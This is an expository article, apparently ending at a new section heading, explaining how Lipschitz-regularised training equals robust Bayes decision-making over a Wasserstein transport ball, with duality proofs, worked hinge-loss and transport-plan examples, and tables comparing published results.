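# Lipschitz regularisation as robust Bayes with a transportation-cost uncertainty set

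## Learning as a decision under an uncertain distribution

Lipschitz regularisation trains a predictive model by minimising its error on the data plus a penalty proportional to a Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which a function's value changes as its input changes. Distributional robustness is a method of making decisions when the probabilities are uncertain. The decision-maker specifies a set of plausible probability distributions and picks the option whose highest average loss across that set is smallest.

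*Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Shi and colleagues, 2021) considers the set of all distributions that can be reached from the data by moving probability within a given transportation cost. It proves that the worst-case average loss over this set never exceeds the average training loss plus a Lipschitz penalty, and that the two are equal under conditions that include convexity of the loss. When they are equal, training with the penalty applies a decision rule that statisticians call robust Bayes.

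### Average training loss and how it misleads

An outcome ω is a single data point. In supervised learning, it is a pair (x, y) of an input x, such as an image, and a label y. A learned function h maps inputs to predictions, and a loss measures how far a prediction is from the label. For a fixed h, the loss depends only on the outcome, so we can write it as a function f(ω). With absolute error, for example, f(x, y) = |h(x) − y|. If outcomes come from a distribution P, the expected loss E_P(f) is the average of f weighted by the probabilities in P. Ideally, the learner would choose the h that minimises E_P(f).

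The learner does not know P and has only N training points. The usual response is to replace P with the empirical distribution μ, which gives each training point probability 1/N, so E_μ(f) is the average training loss. Choosing h to minimise this average is called empirical risk minimisation in machine learning and sample average approximation in operations research.

A small example shows how the substitution can fail. Suppose that x is uniform on [0, 2] and independent of the label, which is 1 or 1.3 with equal probability. The two training points are close together, at (1, 1) and (1.1, 1.3). The straight line through both, h₁(x) = 3x − 2, has an average training loss of zero, while the constant prediction h₂(x) = 1.15 misses each label by 0.15 and so has a training loss of 0.15. Under the true distribution, the constant still has an expected loss of 0.15, but the line has an expected loss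 of about 1.51 because its predictions range from −2 at x = 0 to 4 at x = 2.

The same effect occurs with more than two points. For a function fixed in advance, the average training loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, but choosing the function with the lowest estimate favours those whose estimates happen to be too low. Averaged over possible samples, the lowest training loss therefore cannot exceed the lowest true expected loss, and it is usually smaller. Different fields discovered this effect separately, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) lists several of their names for it, including "optimizer's curse", "error maximization", "optimization bias" and "overfitting".

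Under standard conditions, this problem disappears in the limit of infinite data. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) accordingly places the danger at small and moderate N, and *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Papagoudis and Boskos, 2026) points out that the method offers no guarantee at any finite sample size. Cranko and colleagues address two practical concerns by changing the objective to allow for error in μ. A learner can rarely be certain of having enough samples, especially with high-dimensional data, and also wants good performance away from the sample points.

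### The robust Bayes rule

*Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) presents the rule as a game between Decision Maker and Nature, which is whatever process generates the outcome. Decision Maker chooses an act a, Nature then reveals the outcome ω, and Decision Maker suffers the loss L(ω, a). Nature's move does not depend on the act, so the two moves are in effect simultaneous. In learning, the act is the choice of a function h, and L(ω, a) is the loss f(ω) of that function.

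If the decision maker knows that ω comes from P, or uses P to express personal uncertainty about ω, they judge an act a by its expected loss L(P, a). An act that minimises this loss is a Bayes act against P. With squared error, L(ω, a) = (ω − a)², the Bayes act is the mean of P, and its expected loss is the variance of P.

Now suppose Decision Maker knows only that P belongs to some set Γ. Grünwald and Dawid restrict the game to match: Nature selects a distribution P from Γ, and Decision Maker pays L(P, a). The robust Bayes act, or Γ-minimax act, is the one that achieves

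inf over acts a of ( sup over P in Γ of L(P, a) ).

Here sup (the supremum) is the least upper bound, which equals the maximum when one exists, and inf (the infimum) is the greatest lower bound, which likewise equals the minimum when one exists.

Suppose an outcome is either 0 or 1, and the probability p of a 1 lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Decision Maker must announce a number a and incurs the squared error as a loss. The expected loss is p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)a² = a² + p(1 − 2a). When a is below 0.5, this rises with p, so the worst case is p = 0.6; when a is above 0.5, it falls with p, so the worst case is p = 0.2. The worst-case loss is lowest at a = 0.5, where the expected loss is 0.25 for every p. Announcing the midpoint of the interval, 0.4, gives a higher worst-case loss of 0.28, reached at p = 0.6.

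Grünwald and Dawid allow Decision Maker to randomise, which can lower the worst-case expected loss. Suppose Decision Maker must guess 0 or 1 and loses 1 for a wrong guess. If Γ contains every distribution on the two outcomes, the worst-case expected loss is 1 for either fixed guess and one half for a fair coin toss. Nature gains nothing from randomising when Γ is convex, because choosing at random among members of Γ amounts to choosing their mixture, which is already in Γ. Cranko and colleagues minimise over single functions, without randomised acts.

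Herbert Robbins proposed the rule in 1951, decades before its use in machine learning. Grünwald and Dawid cite the 1985 edition of James Berger's textbook *Statistical Decision Theory and Bayesian Analysis* for it. Vidakovic (2000), in *Γ-Minimax*, places it between two better-known approaches. It reduces to ordinary Bayesian decision-making when Γ contains a single distribution and to the minimax rule when Γ contains every distribution. The minimax rule guards against the worst outcome, however improbable.

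Operations researchers derived the same formula in a different way. They call it distributionally robust optimisation and call Γ the "ambiguity set". Kuhn and colleagues credit Herbert Scarf with the first work of this kind, a 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. They also connect the rule with ambiguity aversion, the preference for bets with known odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one whose mixture they do not know.

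People often behave this way, but that does not settle whether they should. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether to adopt the rule, and they warn that Γ-minimax, "like all minimax approaches, is not without problems of its own".

### What "Bayes" means here

In "robust Bayes", the word "Bayes" refers only to the Bayes act, the act with the lowest expected loss against a distribution. The uncertain distribution here is the one that generates data points. Unlike an analyst in ordinary Bayesian statistics, a learner who trains with a Lipschitz penalty puts no prior on the parameters of h and computes no posterior for them.

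Much of the older work on robust Bayes concerned priors. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. In a typical problem, Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, considered all the priors obtained by replacing a fraction ε of a base prior with another distribution. One of their two questions was how far the posterior probability of a given set can move as the prior ranges over this class. The answer is a range of posterior probabilities, and finding it doesn't require a loss or an act, unlike training a classifier.

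The Γ-minimax branch of the tradition has exactly the form above, provided one changes what counts as the outcome. Let the outcome be a parameter θ, and let Γ be a set of priors for θ. The act becomes a decision rule δ that turns observed data into an estimate, and L(θ, δ) is the average loss of δ over the data that θ would generate. The robust rule is then

inf over δ of ( sup over priors π in Γ of L(π, δ) ),

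the same expression with new letters. The 0-or-1 example reads either way. The outcome may be the label of the next data point, in which case p describes the data source. It may instead be a settled but unknown fact, such as whether a machine part is defective, and then p is a prior probability. In both readings the answer is 0.5.

*Bridging Bayesian and Minimax Mean Square Error Estimation* (2019) considers how to estimate an unknown vector from an observation with a small mean square error. The ambiguity set contains priors for the vector. If the set shrinks to one prior, the solution is the standard Bayesian estimator.

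The two readings are connected, because a statistical model turns a set of priors into a set of distributions over data. The model is a family of distributions for the data, one for each θ. Drawing θ from a prior and then a data point from the distribution for that θ gives a single mixture distribution over data points. Grünwald and Dawid use this construction with regret as the loss in the parameter game. Regret is the expected loss of an act minus the lowest expected loss achievable when θ is known. An act is then a Bayes act against a prior exactly when it is a Bayes act against the corresponding mixture. The robust acts in the two games can still differ, because the term that regret subtracts varies with θ. The uncertainty set behind Lipschitz regularisation does not require a statistical model or θ, so from here on an outcome is a data point again and Γ is a set of distributions over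 data points.

### The cost of moving probability

Cranko and colleagues take Γ to be the set of distributions near a reference distribution μ, usually the empirical one. They measure nearness by the effort it takes to turn one distribution into another.

Kuhn and colleagues offer the picture of two piles of sand. To give the first pile the shape of the second, one needs a plan that specifies how much sand goes from each place to each other place. The mathematical name for such a plan is a coupling. A coupling of μ and ν is a joint distribution π over pairs (ω, ω′) in which ω on its own has distribution μ and ω′ on its own has distribution ν. The probability of a pair is the amount that travels from ω to ω′. A ground cost c(ω, ω′) sets the price of moving one unit of probability along that route, and staying put is free. The price of the whole plan is the average of c under π, and the transportation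 cost is the price of the cheapest plan:

cost_c(μ, ν) = inf over couplings π of μ and ν of E_π(c).

A case small enough to do by hand has three locations on a line, at 0, 1 and 3. Let μ put probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on them, let ν put 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on them, and let the ground cost be distance. Location 0 has 0.3 too much, location 1 has 0.2 too little and location 3 has 0.1 too little. One plan sends the surplus straight to where it is missing:

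| From \ to | 0 | 1 | 3 | Total (μ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total (ν) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |

The row totals equal μ and the column totals equal ν, so this plan is a coupling. Its transportation cost is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.5. Spreading the sand from every location in the proportions of ν would raise the transportation cost to 1.26.

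No plan can cost less than 0.5. The mean of μ is 0.9 and the mean of ν is 1.4, so any plan must shift the mean by 0.5. Moving an amount m of probability over a distance d costs m × d and shifts the mean by at most that much.

The optimal plan depends on the ground cost c. If c is squared distance, the plan in the table has a total cost of 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.1, because squaring penalises the long move from 0 to 3. Moving 0.3 from 0 to 1 and 0.1 from 1 to 3 lowers the total to 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.7. When c is a metric (an ordinary distance), the transportation cost is the 1-Wasserstein distance. When c is the p-th power of a metric, the p-th root of the transportation cost is the p-Wasserstein distance.

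The transport ball of radius r around μ is the set of all distributions within transportation cost r:

B_c(μ, r) = { ν : cost_c(μ, ν) ≤ r }.

In the example with plain distance, ν belongs to the ball around μ when r is at least 0.5. The radius limits the average cost of the whole transport plan, with no separate limit on any one data point. With 100 training points, distance as the ground cost and r = 0.1, the ball contains both the distribution that shifts every point by 0.1 and the one that leaves 99 points alone and moves the last by 10. Both can put probability where the sample has none. The ball is convex because the transportation cost is a convex function of ν, so here too Nature gains nothing by randomising.

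Most authors centre the ball on the empirical distribution, but the definition does not require this. Guo centres it on the output of a predictive model and proves that the usual guarantee still holds as long as the ball contains the true distribution with the required probability. Whenever the ball contains the true distribution, the true expected loss of the chosen act cannot exceed the worst-case value over the ball, wherever the ball is centred.

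### The Lipschitz constant and the two objectives

The same ground cost gives a measure of steepness. The Lipschitz constant of a loss f relative to c, written lip_c(f), is the smallest number λ ≥ 0 such that

|f(ω) − f(ω′)| ≤ λ · c(ω, ω′) for all outcomes ω and ω′.

If c is a metric, this is the usual Lipschitz constant. If no finite λ satisfies the inequality, the constant is infinite. This happens with squared error on an unbounded space when c is distance, because the slope of a parabola grows without limit.

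The definition applies to the loss, which can be steeper than the model. Let the ground cost be |x − x′| + |y − y′|, so that a shift in the label counts as much as an equal shift in the input. In the earlier example with two training points, the line has loss |3x − 2 − y|. This loss changes by at most 3 per unit of x and at most 1 per unit of y, so its Lipschitz constant is 3. The constant function in that example has zero slope, but its loss |1.15 − y| has Lipschitz constant 1 because the loss still changes with the label.

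A learner who distrusts μ now has two objectives to consider. The first is the worst-case risk, which is the robust Bayes criterion with the transport ball as Γ:

sup over ν in B_c(μ, r) of E_ν(f).

The second is the regularised risk:

E_μ(f) + r · lip_c(f).

With either risk, the learner picks the function h whose loss f makes the risk smallest. The worst-case risk is what the learner wants to minimise, but computing it appears to require a search through infinitely many distributions. Computing the regularised risk requires only the average training loss and one other number.

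For the two functions in the example, with r = 0.1, the regularised risk of the line is 0 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.30, and that of the constant is 0.15 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.25. The constant, which is the better choice, now has the lower risk. Below r = 0.075, the penalty is too small to outweigh the line's perfect fit.

The worst-case risk gives the same figures. Against the line, Nature can use the whole budget to move both training points 0.1 to the right, which raises the expected loss from 0 to 0.30. Against the constant, Nature's best move is to push the labels apart, from 1 and 1.3 to 0.9 and 1.4, which raises the expected loss from 0.15 to 0.25. No distribution in the ball gives either function a higher expected loss. For other losses, the regularised risk can be strictly greater than the worst-case risk.

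Both objectives presuppose the transport ball, but the robust Bayes rule takes Γ as given and can be applied with any Γ. If Γ contains only μ, which is the ball of radius zero under a metric, the rule minimises average training loss. If Γ contains every distribution, the criterion becomes the highest loss at any single outcome, which is infinite for the line in the example when the range of inputs is unbounded. Papagoudis and Boskos describe the choice between such extremes as a trade-off, since overly large sets lead to conservative decisions and overly small ones fail to protect. Size is only part of the choice. Γ could also consist of the distributions with a given mean and variance, as in Scarf's newsvendor problem, or of those close to μ by some measure other than transport. Cranko and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the robust Bayes framework "leaves open the choice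 as to which uncertainty set is most appropriate".

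## How the worst case becomes a Lipschitz penalty

A short argument about transport plans shows that the worst-case risk never exceeds the regularised risk. Proving that they are equal requires a duality theorem and a convex loss.

### The penalty as an upper bound

Take any distribution ν in the ball and any coupling π of μ and ν. Under π, ω has distribution μ and ω′ has distribution ν, so the difference between the two expected losses is the average change in loss along the plan:

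E_ν(f) − E_μ(f) = E_π( f(ω′) − f(ω) ).

By the definition of the Lipschitz constant, f(ω′) − f(ω) is at most lip_c(f) · c(ω, ω′) for every pair. Averaging over the plan gives

E_ν(f) − E_μ(f) ≤ lip_c(f) · E_π(c).

The left-hand side is the same for every plan, so we are free to pick a cheap one. Some plans cost as little as the transportation cost, or come as close to it as we like, and that cost is at most r for every ν in the ball. Therefore

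sup over ν in B_c(μ, r) of E_ν(f) ≤ E_μ(f) + r · lip_c(f).

The bound holds for any loss that has a finite average under μ and a finite Lipschitz constant, regardless of the loss's shape, the kind of outcome or the choice of μ. It applies to a deep network that classifies images as well as to a straight line.

Kuhn and colleagues derive the same bound from Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. When c is a metric, the transportation cost between two distributions equals the largest gap between their expectations over all functions with Lipschitz constant 1. Dividing f by its Lipschitz constant gives such a function, so the expectation of this rescaled function can change by at most r within the ball. The duality also implies that, for any two fixed distributions, some functions with Lipschitz constant 1 produce gaps arbitrarily close to the transportation cost. For a learner, however, f is fixed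 and the distribution varies, so the argument so far does not show whether some distribution in the ball brings a given loss up to the bound.

The bound alone guarantees, for example, that a function with a regularised risk of 0.4 has an expected loss of at most 0.4 under every distribution in the ball. But the penalty could be much larger than the worst-case increase in expected loss, and a learner who minimises the regularised risk might then choose a flatter function over the robust Bayes act.

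### A price for transport

To compute the worst case exactly, we can write Nature's problem in terms of plans. Nature chooses a joint distribution π, whose first component has distribution μ, to maximise E_π(f(ω′)) while keeping the cost E_π(c) within the budget r. Both the objective and the budget constraint are linear in π.

A standard device in optimisation is to replace a budget with a price. Suppose that Nature may move as much probability as it likes but must pay λ for each unit of transportation cost. The problem then separates into one small problem for each starting point. From ω, the best destination a is the one with the highest loss after subtracting the charge for getting there:

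f_λ(ω) = sup over outcomes a of ( f(a) − λ · c(ω, a) ).

Every price gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk. For any ν in the ball and any plan π from μ to ν,

E_ν(f) = E_π( f(ω′) − λ · c(ω, ω′) ) + λ · E_π(c).

The first term on the right is at most E_μ(f_λ), because f_λ(ω) is the supremum over all destinations for ω. The second term is at most λr when the plan's transportation cost is at most r. (If no plan attains the minimum transportation cost exactly, taking a limit gives the same result.) So the worst-case risk is at most λr + E_μ(f_λ) for every λ ≥ 0, and minimising over λ gives the tightest such bound.

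Strong duality is the fact that the lowest of these bounds is exact:

sup over ν in B_c(μ, r) of E_ν(f) = inf over λ ≥ 0 of ( λr + E_μ(f_λ) ).

Cranko and colleagues take this theorem from Jose Blanchet and Karthyek Murthy's *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2019), and describe it as the most general result of its kind at the time. It holds on any Polish space, including ℝ^d and every separable Banach space. The ground cost must be lower semicontinuous and equal zero when a point does not move. The loss must be upper semicontinuous, so it may jump but must take the higher value where it does.

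The right-hand side has one unknown, λ, but evaluating it requires a search for the best destination from each data point. This search can be hard, though in the cases relevant here the Lipschitz constant determines its result.

### When the price reaches the Lipschitz constant

Staying at ω has zero transportation cost, so f_λ(ω) is never below f(ω). If λ is at least lip_c(f), moving from ω to a raises the loss by at most lip_c(f) · c(ω, a), and the penalty λ · c(ω, a) is at least that large. No move gives a penalised loss above f(ω), so f_λ(ω) = f(ω) for every ω.

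For λ ≥ lip_c(f), the dual objective is λr + E_μ(f), which increases with λ. Its minimum over this range is at λ = lip_c(f), where it equals the regularised risk. This proves the upper bound again, but the bound could be loose if a smaller λ gives a lower value. Reducing λ below lip_c(f) lowers λr by r per unit, but it also lets some moves increase f by more than λ times their transportation cost, which raises E_μ(f_λ). The worst-case risk is less than the regularised risk only if, for some λ, the decrease in λr exceeds the increase in E_μ(f_λ).

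For a convex loss on the whole space, the saving never wins, because f_λ is infinite at every price below the Lipschitz constant. A convex function lies on or below the straight line between any two points of its graph, and on or above the same line extended past either of them. Let the ground cost be a norm, c(ω, a) = ‖a − ω‖, and let λ be smaller than the Lipschitz constant. Then there are two points p and q between which the loss rises by more than λ per unit of distance:

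f(q) − f(p) = s · ‖q − p‖, with s > λ.

Now go from p through q and keep going, to a point a at distance t from p. Because f is convex, its value there is at least f(p) + st. By the triangle inequality, the distance from any starting point ω to a is at most ‖p − ω‖ + t. Therefore

f(a) − λ‖a − ω‖ ≥ f(p) − λ‖p − ω‖ + (s − λ)t,

and the right-hand side grows without limit as t increases. This is true even if the loss is flat around ω, since a long enough journey always reaches the steep part and recovers the cost of getting there.

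The infimum over λ therefore occurs at the Lipschitz constant, and for a convex loss

sup over ν in B_c(μ, r) of E_ν(f) = E_μ(f) + r · lip_c(f).

Cranko and colleagues prove this equality for any reference distribution on a separable Banach space, which includes ℝ^d and many infinite-dimensional spaces. The loss must be closed and convex, with a finite Lipschitz constant and a finite average under μ. Their own proof treats f(a) − λc(ω, a) as a difference of two convex functions and applies known results about maximising such differences. The same theorem bounds the slack for non-convex losses. The argument above also requires the ray to extend indefinitely, so the equality can fail when the inputs are bounded.

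The equality matters for training only if it holds for every function the learner might choose. The two objectives then have the same value for each function, so minimising the average loss plus the penalty yields the robust Bayes act for the transport ball. The weight on the penalty, which practitioners usually tune, is the radius of the ball.

### A worked example

Let the loss be f(x) = max(0, 1 − 2x), which is the hinge loss of the linear classifier h(x) = 2x on points labelled +1, and let the ground cost be distance. Suppose the three training points are at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, and r = 0.1.

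The training losses are 0.6, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.2. The loss falls at a rate of 2 below 0.5 and is flat above it, so its Lipschitz constant is 2. The penalty is therefore 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and the regularised risk is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

Nature can reach this value by using the whole budget on the first point. Each point has probability 1/3, so moving one of them a distance of 0.3 has a transportation cost of 0.1. Moving the first point from 0.2 to −0.1 raises its loss from 0.6 to 1.2, and the average loss becomes 1.2 / 3 = 0.4. Spreading the budget evenly raises the average much less. If all three points move 0.1 to the left, the second and third are still on the flat part of the loss, so the losses are 0.8, 0 and 0, with an average of about 0.27.

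The dual problem gives the same answer. When λ ≥ 2, f_λ equals f and the dual objective is 0.1λ + 0.2, which is 0.4 at λ = 2 and increases with λ. When λ = 1.5, moving a point from 0.2 to −10 gives a loss of 21 and a transport penalty of 1.5 × 10.2 = 15.3, a difference of 5.7. Moving it to −100 gives a difference of 50.7, and the difference grows without bound as the point moves farther. The dual objective is infinite for every λ < 2, so its minimum is 0.4.

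The multiplier λ = 2 also determines which points can move in a worst-case distribution. For each possible move, compare the loss at the destination minus λ times the distance moved with the loss from staying put. For the point at 0.2, every move to the left gives 0.6, the same as staying. Moving into the steep region gives −0.2 for the point at 0.6 and −1 for the point at 1.0, both less than the 0 from staying. Only the first point therefore moves, but how far it moves is not unique. Moving half its mass twice as far, to −0.4, and leaving the other half in place has the same transportation cost of 0.1 and gives the same average loss of 0.4.

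A worst-case distribution need not exist, as a small change to the data shows. If the training points are at 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, all three losses are zero. The regularised risk is now 0.2, and the equality still holds because the loss and the ball's shape have not changed. But moving the whole first point by 0.3, to 0.3, raises its loss only to 0.4 and the average to about 0.13, because the loss is flat for the first 0.1 of the move.

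Nature can raise the expected loss by moving less probability further. If only a fraction γ of the first point's probability moves, the budget allows a distance of 0.3/γ, and the expected loss is 0.2 − γ/15. This is 0.133 with γ = 1 and 0.193 with γ = 0.1, and it approaches 0.2 as γ shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2019) uses distributions of this kind, which split a single training point, to approach the worst case for linear regression.

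Kuhn and colleagues prove the equality more generally, without the ray argument. They shift a fraction q of the reference distribution a distance r/q in the direction of steepest increase. The transportation cost is r for any q, and for a convex loss the gain approaches r · lip_c(f) as q goes to zero. They note that the supremum usually has no maximiser. For example, the slope of the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−z)) approaches its steepest value only as z goes to minus infinity, so a linear classifier with non-zero weights has no worst-case distribution for any training set. In such cases, the full penalty corresponds to placing a vanishing share of the probability on extremely remote outcomes, and small shifts of the training points account for only part of it.

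### From the loss to the learned function

The penalty so far concerns the loss f, but people who train models usually want to constrain the learned function h. The link is the chain of steps from input to loss. In regression the loss has the form L(h(x) − y), and in classification with labels +1 and −1 it has the form L(y · h(x)), where L is a function of one number. If an input moves from x to x′ while its label stays fixed, the prediction changes by at most lip(h) · ‖x − x′‖, and the loss changes by at most lip(L) times the change in the prediction. So

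lip(f) ≤ lip(L) · lip(h).

This inequality can be strict, because the steepest part of h need not coincide with the steepest part of L. For example, h(x) = tanh(x) and the logistic loss both have Lipschitz constant 1, but the constant of the combined loss is only about 0.53. The logistic loss is steepest at large negative values, which tanh never reaches because it stays between −1 and 1.

For a linear model h(x) = ⟨w, x⟩, the sum of the inputs weighted by w, the two sides are equal. The dual norm ‖w‖_* is the largest value of ⟨w, x⟩ over all x with ‖x‖ ≤ 1, so it is the steepest slope of h. With Euclidean distance, the dual norm is the Euclidean length, so w = (3, −4) gives 5. Moving x along the steepest direction takes the prediction through every real number, including the region where L is steepest. The Lipschitz constant of the loss is therefore lip(L) · ‖w‖_*.

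A convex L combined with a linear h also gives a loss that is convex in x, so the equality between the two risks applies. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove that, when moving a label is infinitely expensive and inputs range over the whole space, the worst-case risk of a linear model is

average training loss + r · lip(L) · ‖w‖_*.

This is a familiar kind of objective, with a norm of the weights as the penalty. The factor lip(L) depends on which method the learner uses:

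| Method | Loss L | lip(L) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust regression | Huber loss: quadratic for errors up to δ, linear beyond | δ |
| Support vector regression | size of the error beyond a tolerance ε | 1 |
| Quantile regression at level τ | pinball loss: slopes −τ and 1 − τ on either side of zero | the larger of τ and 1 − τ |
| Support vector machine | hinge loss max(0, 1 − z) | 1 |
| Logistic regression | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 1 |

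Ordinary least squares is missing because the squared error has no finite Lipschitz constant on an unbounded space.

If labels can move too, the regression formula replaces w with (w, −1), whose last entry is the rate at which the error changes with the label. This explains the Lipschitz constants in the earlier example with two training points. The ground cost there was |x − x′| + |y − y′|, whose dual norm is the largest absolute entry. The line has the vector (3, −1), so its Lipschitz constant is 3, and the constant prediction has the vector (0, −1), so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The worst-case and regularised risks agreed for both because their losses are convex in (x, y).

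Many practitioners penalise the squared Euclidean norm of the weights instead. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues point out that no problem of this form produces the squared penalty directly. But for linear classification, the squared and unsquared penalties have the same solutions when their coefficients are matched, a result they credit to earlier work on support vector machines. The matching coefficient is not r, so the coefficient of a squared penalty does not directly give the radius of the ball.

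Labels in classification need separate treatment because they do not form a vector space. Cranko and colleagues handle them in a corollary that sets an infinite cost for changing a label, so the convexity condition applies to the inputs for each label separately. Equality then requires the Lipschitz constant to be the largest of the constants for the labels that occur under μ, because no probability can move to the others. An earlier paper, *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues, 2018), takes the maximum over the labels in the training set. With a linear model and a loss L(y · h(x)), both labels have the same constant, so restricting the maximum to labels that occur makes no difference.

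A neural network applies its layers in turn, and each layer stretches distances by at most its own Lipschitz constant, so the network's constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. The 2018 paper uses this to bound the worst-case risk by the average training loss plus r · lip(L) times that product. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues obtain a similar bound with an extra term for label changes.

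The 2018 derivation applies the linear theory inside a network by splitting it into hidden layers φ, which turn an input into a vector of features, and a final layer whose loss is convex in those features. A softmax layer with cross-entropy loss meets this condition. Moving an input a distance d moves its features by at most lip(φ) · d, so φ turns every distribution within r of the data into a distribution over features within r · lip(φ) of the transformed data. Because the loss is convex in the features, the equality holds exactly in feature space. The result is only an upper bound for the original problem because the larger ball of feature distributions includes some that no distribution over inputs can produce.

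Multiplying the layers' constants adds further slack. Suppose the first layer sends (x₁, x₂) to (2x₁, x₂/2) and the second outputs twice the second coordinate. Each layer has a constant of 2 under Euclidean distance, so their product is 4. But the network returns x₂, and its constant is 1, because the second layer does not use the coordinate that the first one stretches. Cranko and colleagues also replace the product with an average of powers of the layers' norms, which gives a penalty nearly identical to one that Yoshida and Miyato proposed in 2017. The derivation lets us interpret the weight on that penalty in terms of the radius r.

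### From perturbed data to uncertain distributions

The idea of expressing a worst case as a penalty predates the transport ball. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues trace it to Laurent El Ghaoui and Hervé Lebret, who studied least-squares regression with uncertain data in the late 1990s. Their adversary may change every entry of the data table, as long as the square root of the sum of squared changes is at most r. The worst-case length of the error vector is then its original length plus r times the Euclidean norm of (w, −1). The adversary achieves this by shifting each data point along (w, −1) in proportion to its error. Minimising the sum is equivalent to a form of Tikhonov regularisation, which penalises large weights.

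Huan Xu, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor found that changing the adversary's constraint changes the penalty. If each input variable's column of the table has its own limit on how much it can change, robust least squares becomes the Lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and tends to set many of them to zero. They established a similar link between robustness and the penalty in support vector machines. Dimitris Bertsimas and Martin Copenhaver later compiled the conditions under which regularisation is equivalent to robustness to perturbed data.

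In this line of work the adversary moves whole data points. In the transport ball, Nature can also split a point and send the pieces to different places. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues compare the two for linear models, allowing the same average distance in both. Moving whole points never does more damage than choosing a distribution from the ball, and it does equal damage if at least one training point lies where L has its steepest slope. In the worked example, with a point at 0.2, on the steep part, moving it whole reaches 0.4, the supremum over the ball. With all three points on the flat part, moving whole points reaches only 0.133, while the supremum is 0.2.

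Splitting also makes the problem easier to solve. For linear models with suitable losses and norms, the worst case over the ball is a tractable convex problem regardless of the data. When no training point lies on the steepest part of the loss, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues know of no efficient general method for the version in which points must move whole.

Kuhn and colleagues credit Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn (2018) with discovering the connection between the transport ball and Lipschitz regularisation. Other versions followed with different conditions. Rui Gao and Anton Kleywegt had circulated a closely related bound in 2016, and a 2019 tutorial by Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and two co-authors contains both a bound and an equality. Cranko and colleagues compare these results with their own:

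| Result | Relation between the risks | Loss | Ground cost | Reference distribution | Space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and Kleywegt, 2016 | upper bound | condition similar to Lipschitz | power of a metric | empirical | ℝ^d |
| Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2019 | equality | convex Lipschitz loss of a linear classifier | norm | empirical | ℝ^d |
| Kuhn and co-authors' tutorial, 2019 | upper bound | upper semicontinuous | norm | empirical | ℝ^d |
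| Kuhn and co-authors' tutorial, 2019 | equality | convex and Lipschitz | norm | empirical | ℝ^d |
| Cranko and colleagues, 2021 | upper bound | no special condition | no special condition | any | separable Banach |
| Cranko and colleagues, 2021 | equality | convex and Lipschitz relative to c | convex, homogeneous of degree k | any | separable Banach |

The 2019 tutorial already contains the equality for convex losses when the learner has a finite training set of numerical vectors and the ground cost is a norm. The 2021 theorem extends it to infinite-dimensional spaces and to reference distributions other than the empirical one. Allowing other reference distributions matters for balls centred on the output of a predictive model, as in Guo's work. The bound on the slack for non-convex losses is a larger advance, since the earlier papers in the table contain no such bound.

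### Costs that grow faster than distance

The last row of the table appears to widen the theorem in another way. A ground cost that depends only on the displacement v between two points is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying v by a positive number t multiplies the cost by t^k. Norms have degree 1 and squared distance has degree 2. Cranko and colleagues stated the theorem only for degree 1 in their 2020 preprint, but the published version allows any k ≥ 1.

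The additional cases contain nothing except constant losses. Suppose that k is greater than 1 and that f has a finite Lipschitz constant λ relative to c. Take any two points x and x′ with displacement v, and divide the segment between them into n equal pieces. Each piece has displacement v/n and therefore cost c(v)/n^k, so the loss changes by at most λ · c(v)/n^k across it. Adding up the n pieces gives

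|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ n · λ · c(v)/n^k = λ · c(v)/n^(k−1).

The left-hand side doesn't depend on n, and the right-hand side goes to zero as n grows. With squared distance, for example, moving a distance of 1 in a single step has a transportation cost of 1, but the total is 0.1 in ten equal steps and 0.001 in a thousand. So f(x) = f(x′) for every pair of points, which means f is constant. A constant loss has zero penalty and the same expected value under every distribution, so the equality is trivial.

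The published theorem allows a wider range of transportation costs than the preprint, but the extra costs add nothing, and the theorem now requires a Banach space. The preprint covered separable Fréchet spaces, a larger class. Cranko and colleagues explain that the published proof needs a Banach space only because it uses an identity for homogeneous functions.

Degree 1 includes some costs that are not norms, such as a cost of 1 per unit for moving left and 3 per unit for moving right. With f(x) = x, Nature must move probability to the right to raise the expected loss, so a budget of r raises it by at most r/3. The Lipschitz constant defined with an absolute value is 1, because it also counts the decrease in loss from moving left. This makes the penalty three times too large, even though the loss is convex. The equality holds for such costs if the constant is defined as the smallest λ for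 which f(a) − f(ω) ≤ λ · c(ω, a) for all ω and a, where c(ω, a) is the cost per unit of probability of moving from ω to a. The two definitions agree when the cost is a norm.

A transport ball based on squared distance is still a valid uncertainty set, and its worst-case risk can be finite for losses that are far from constant. But its penalty must come from something other than the loss's Lipschitz constant relative to the ground cost.

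## How the ground cost shapes the penalty

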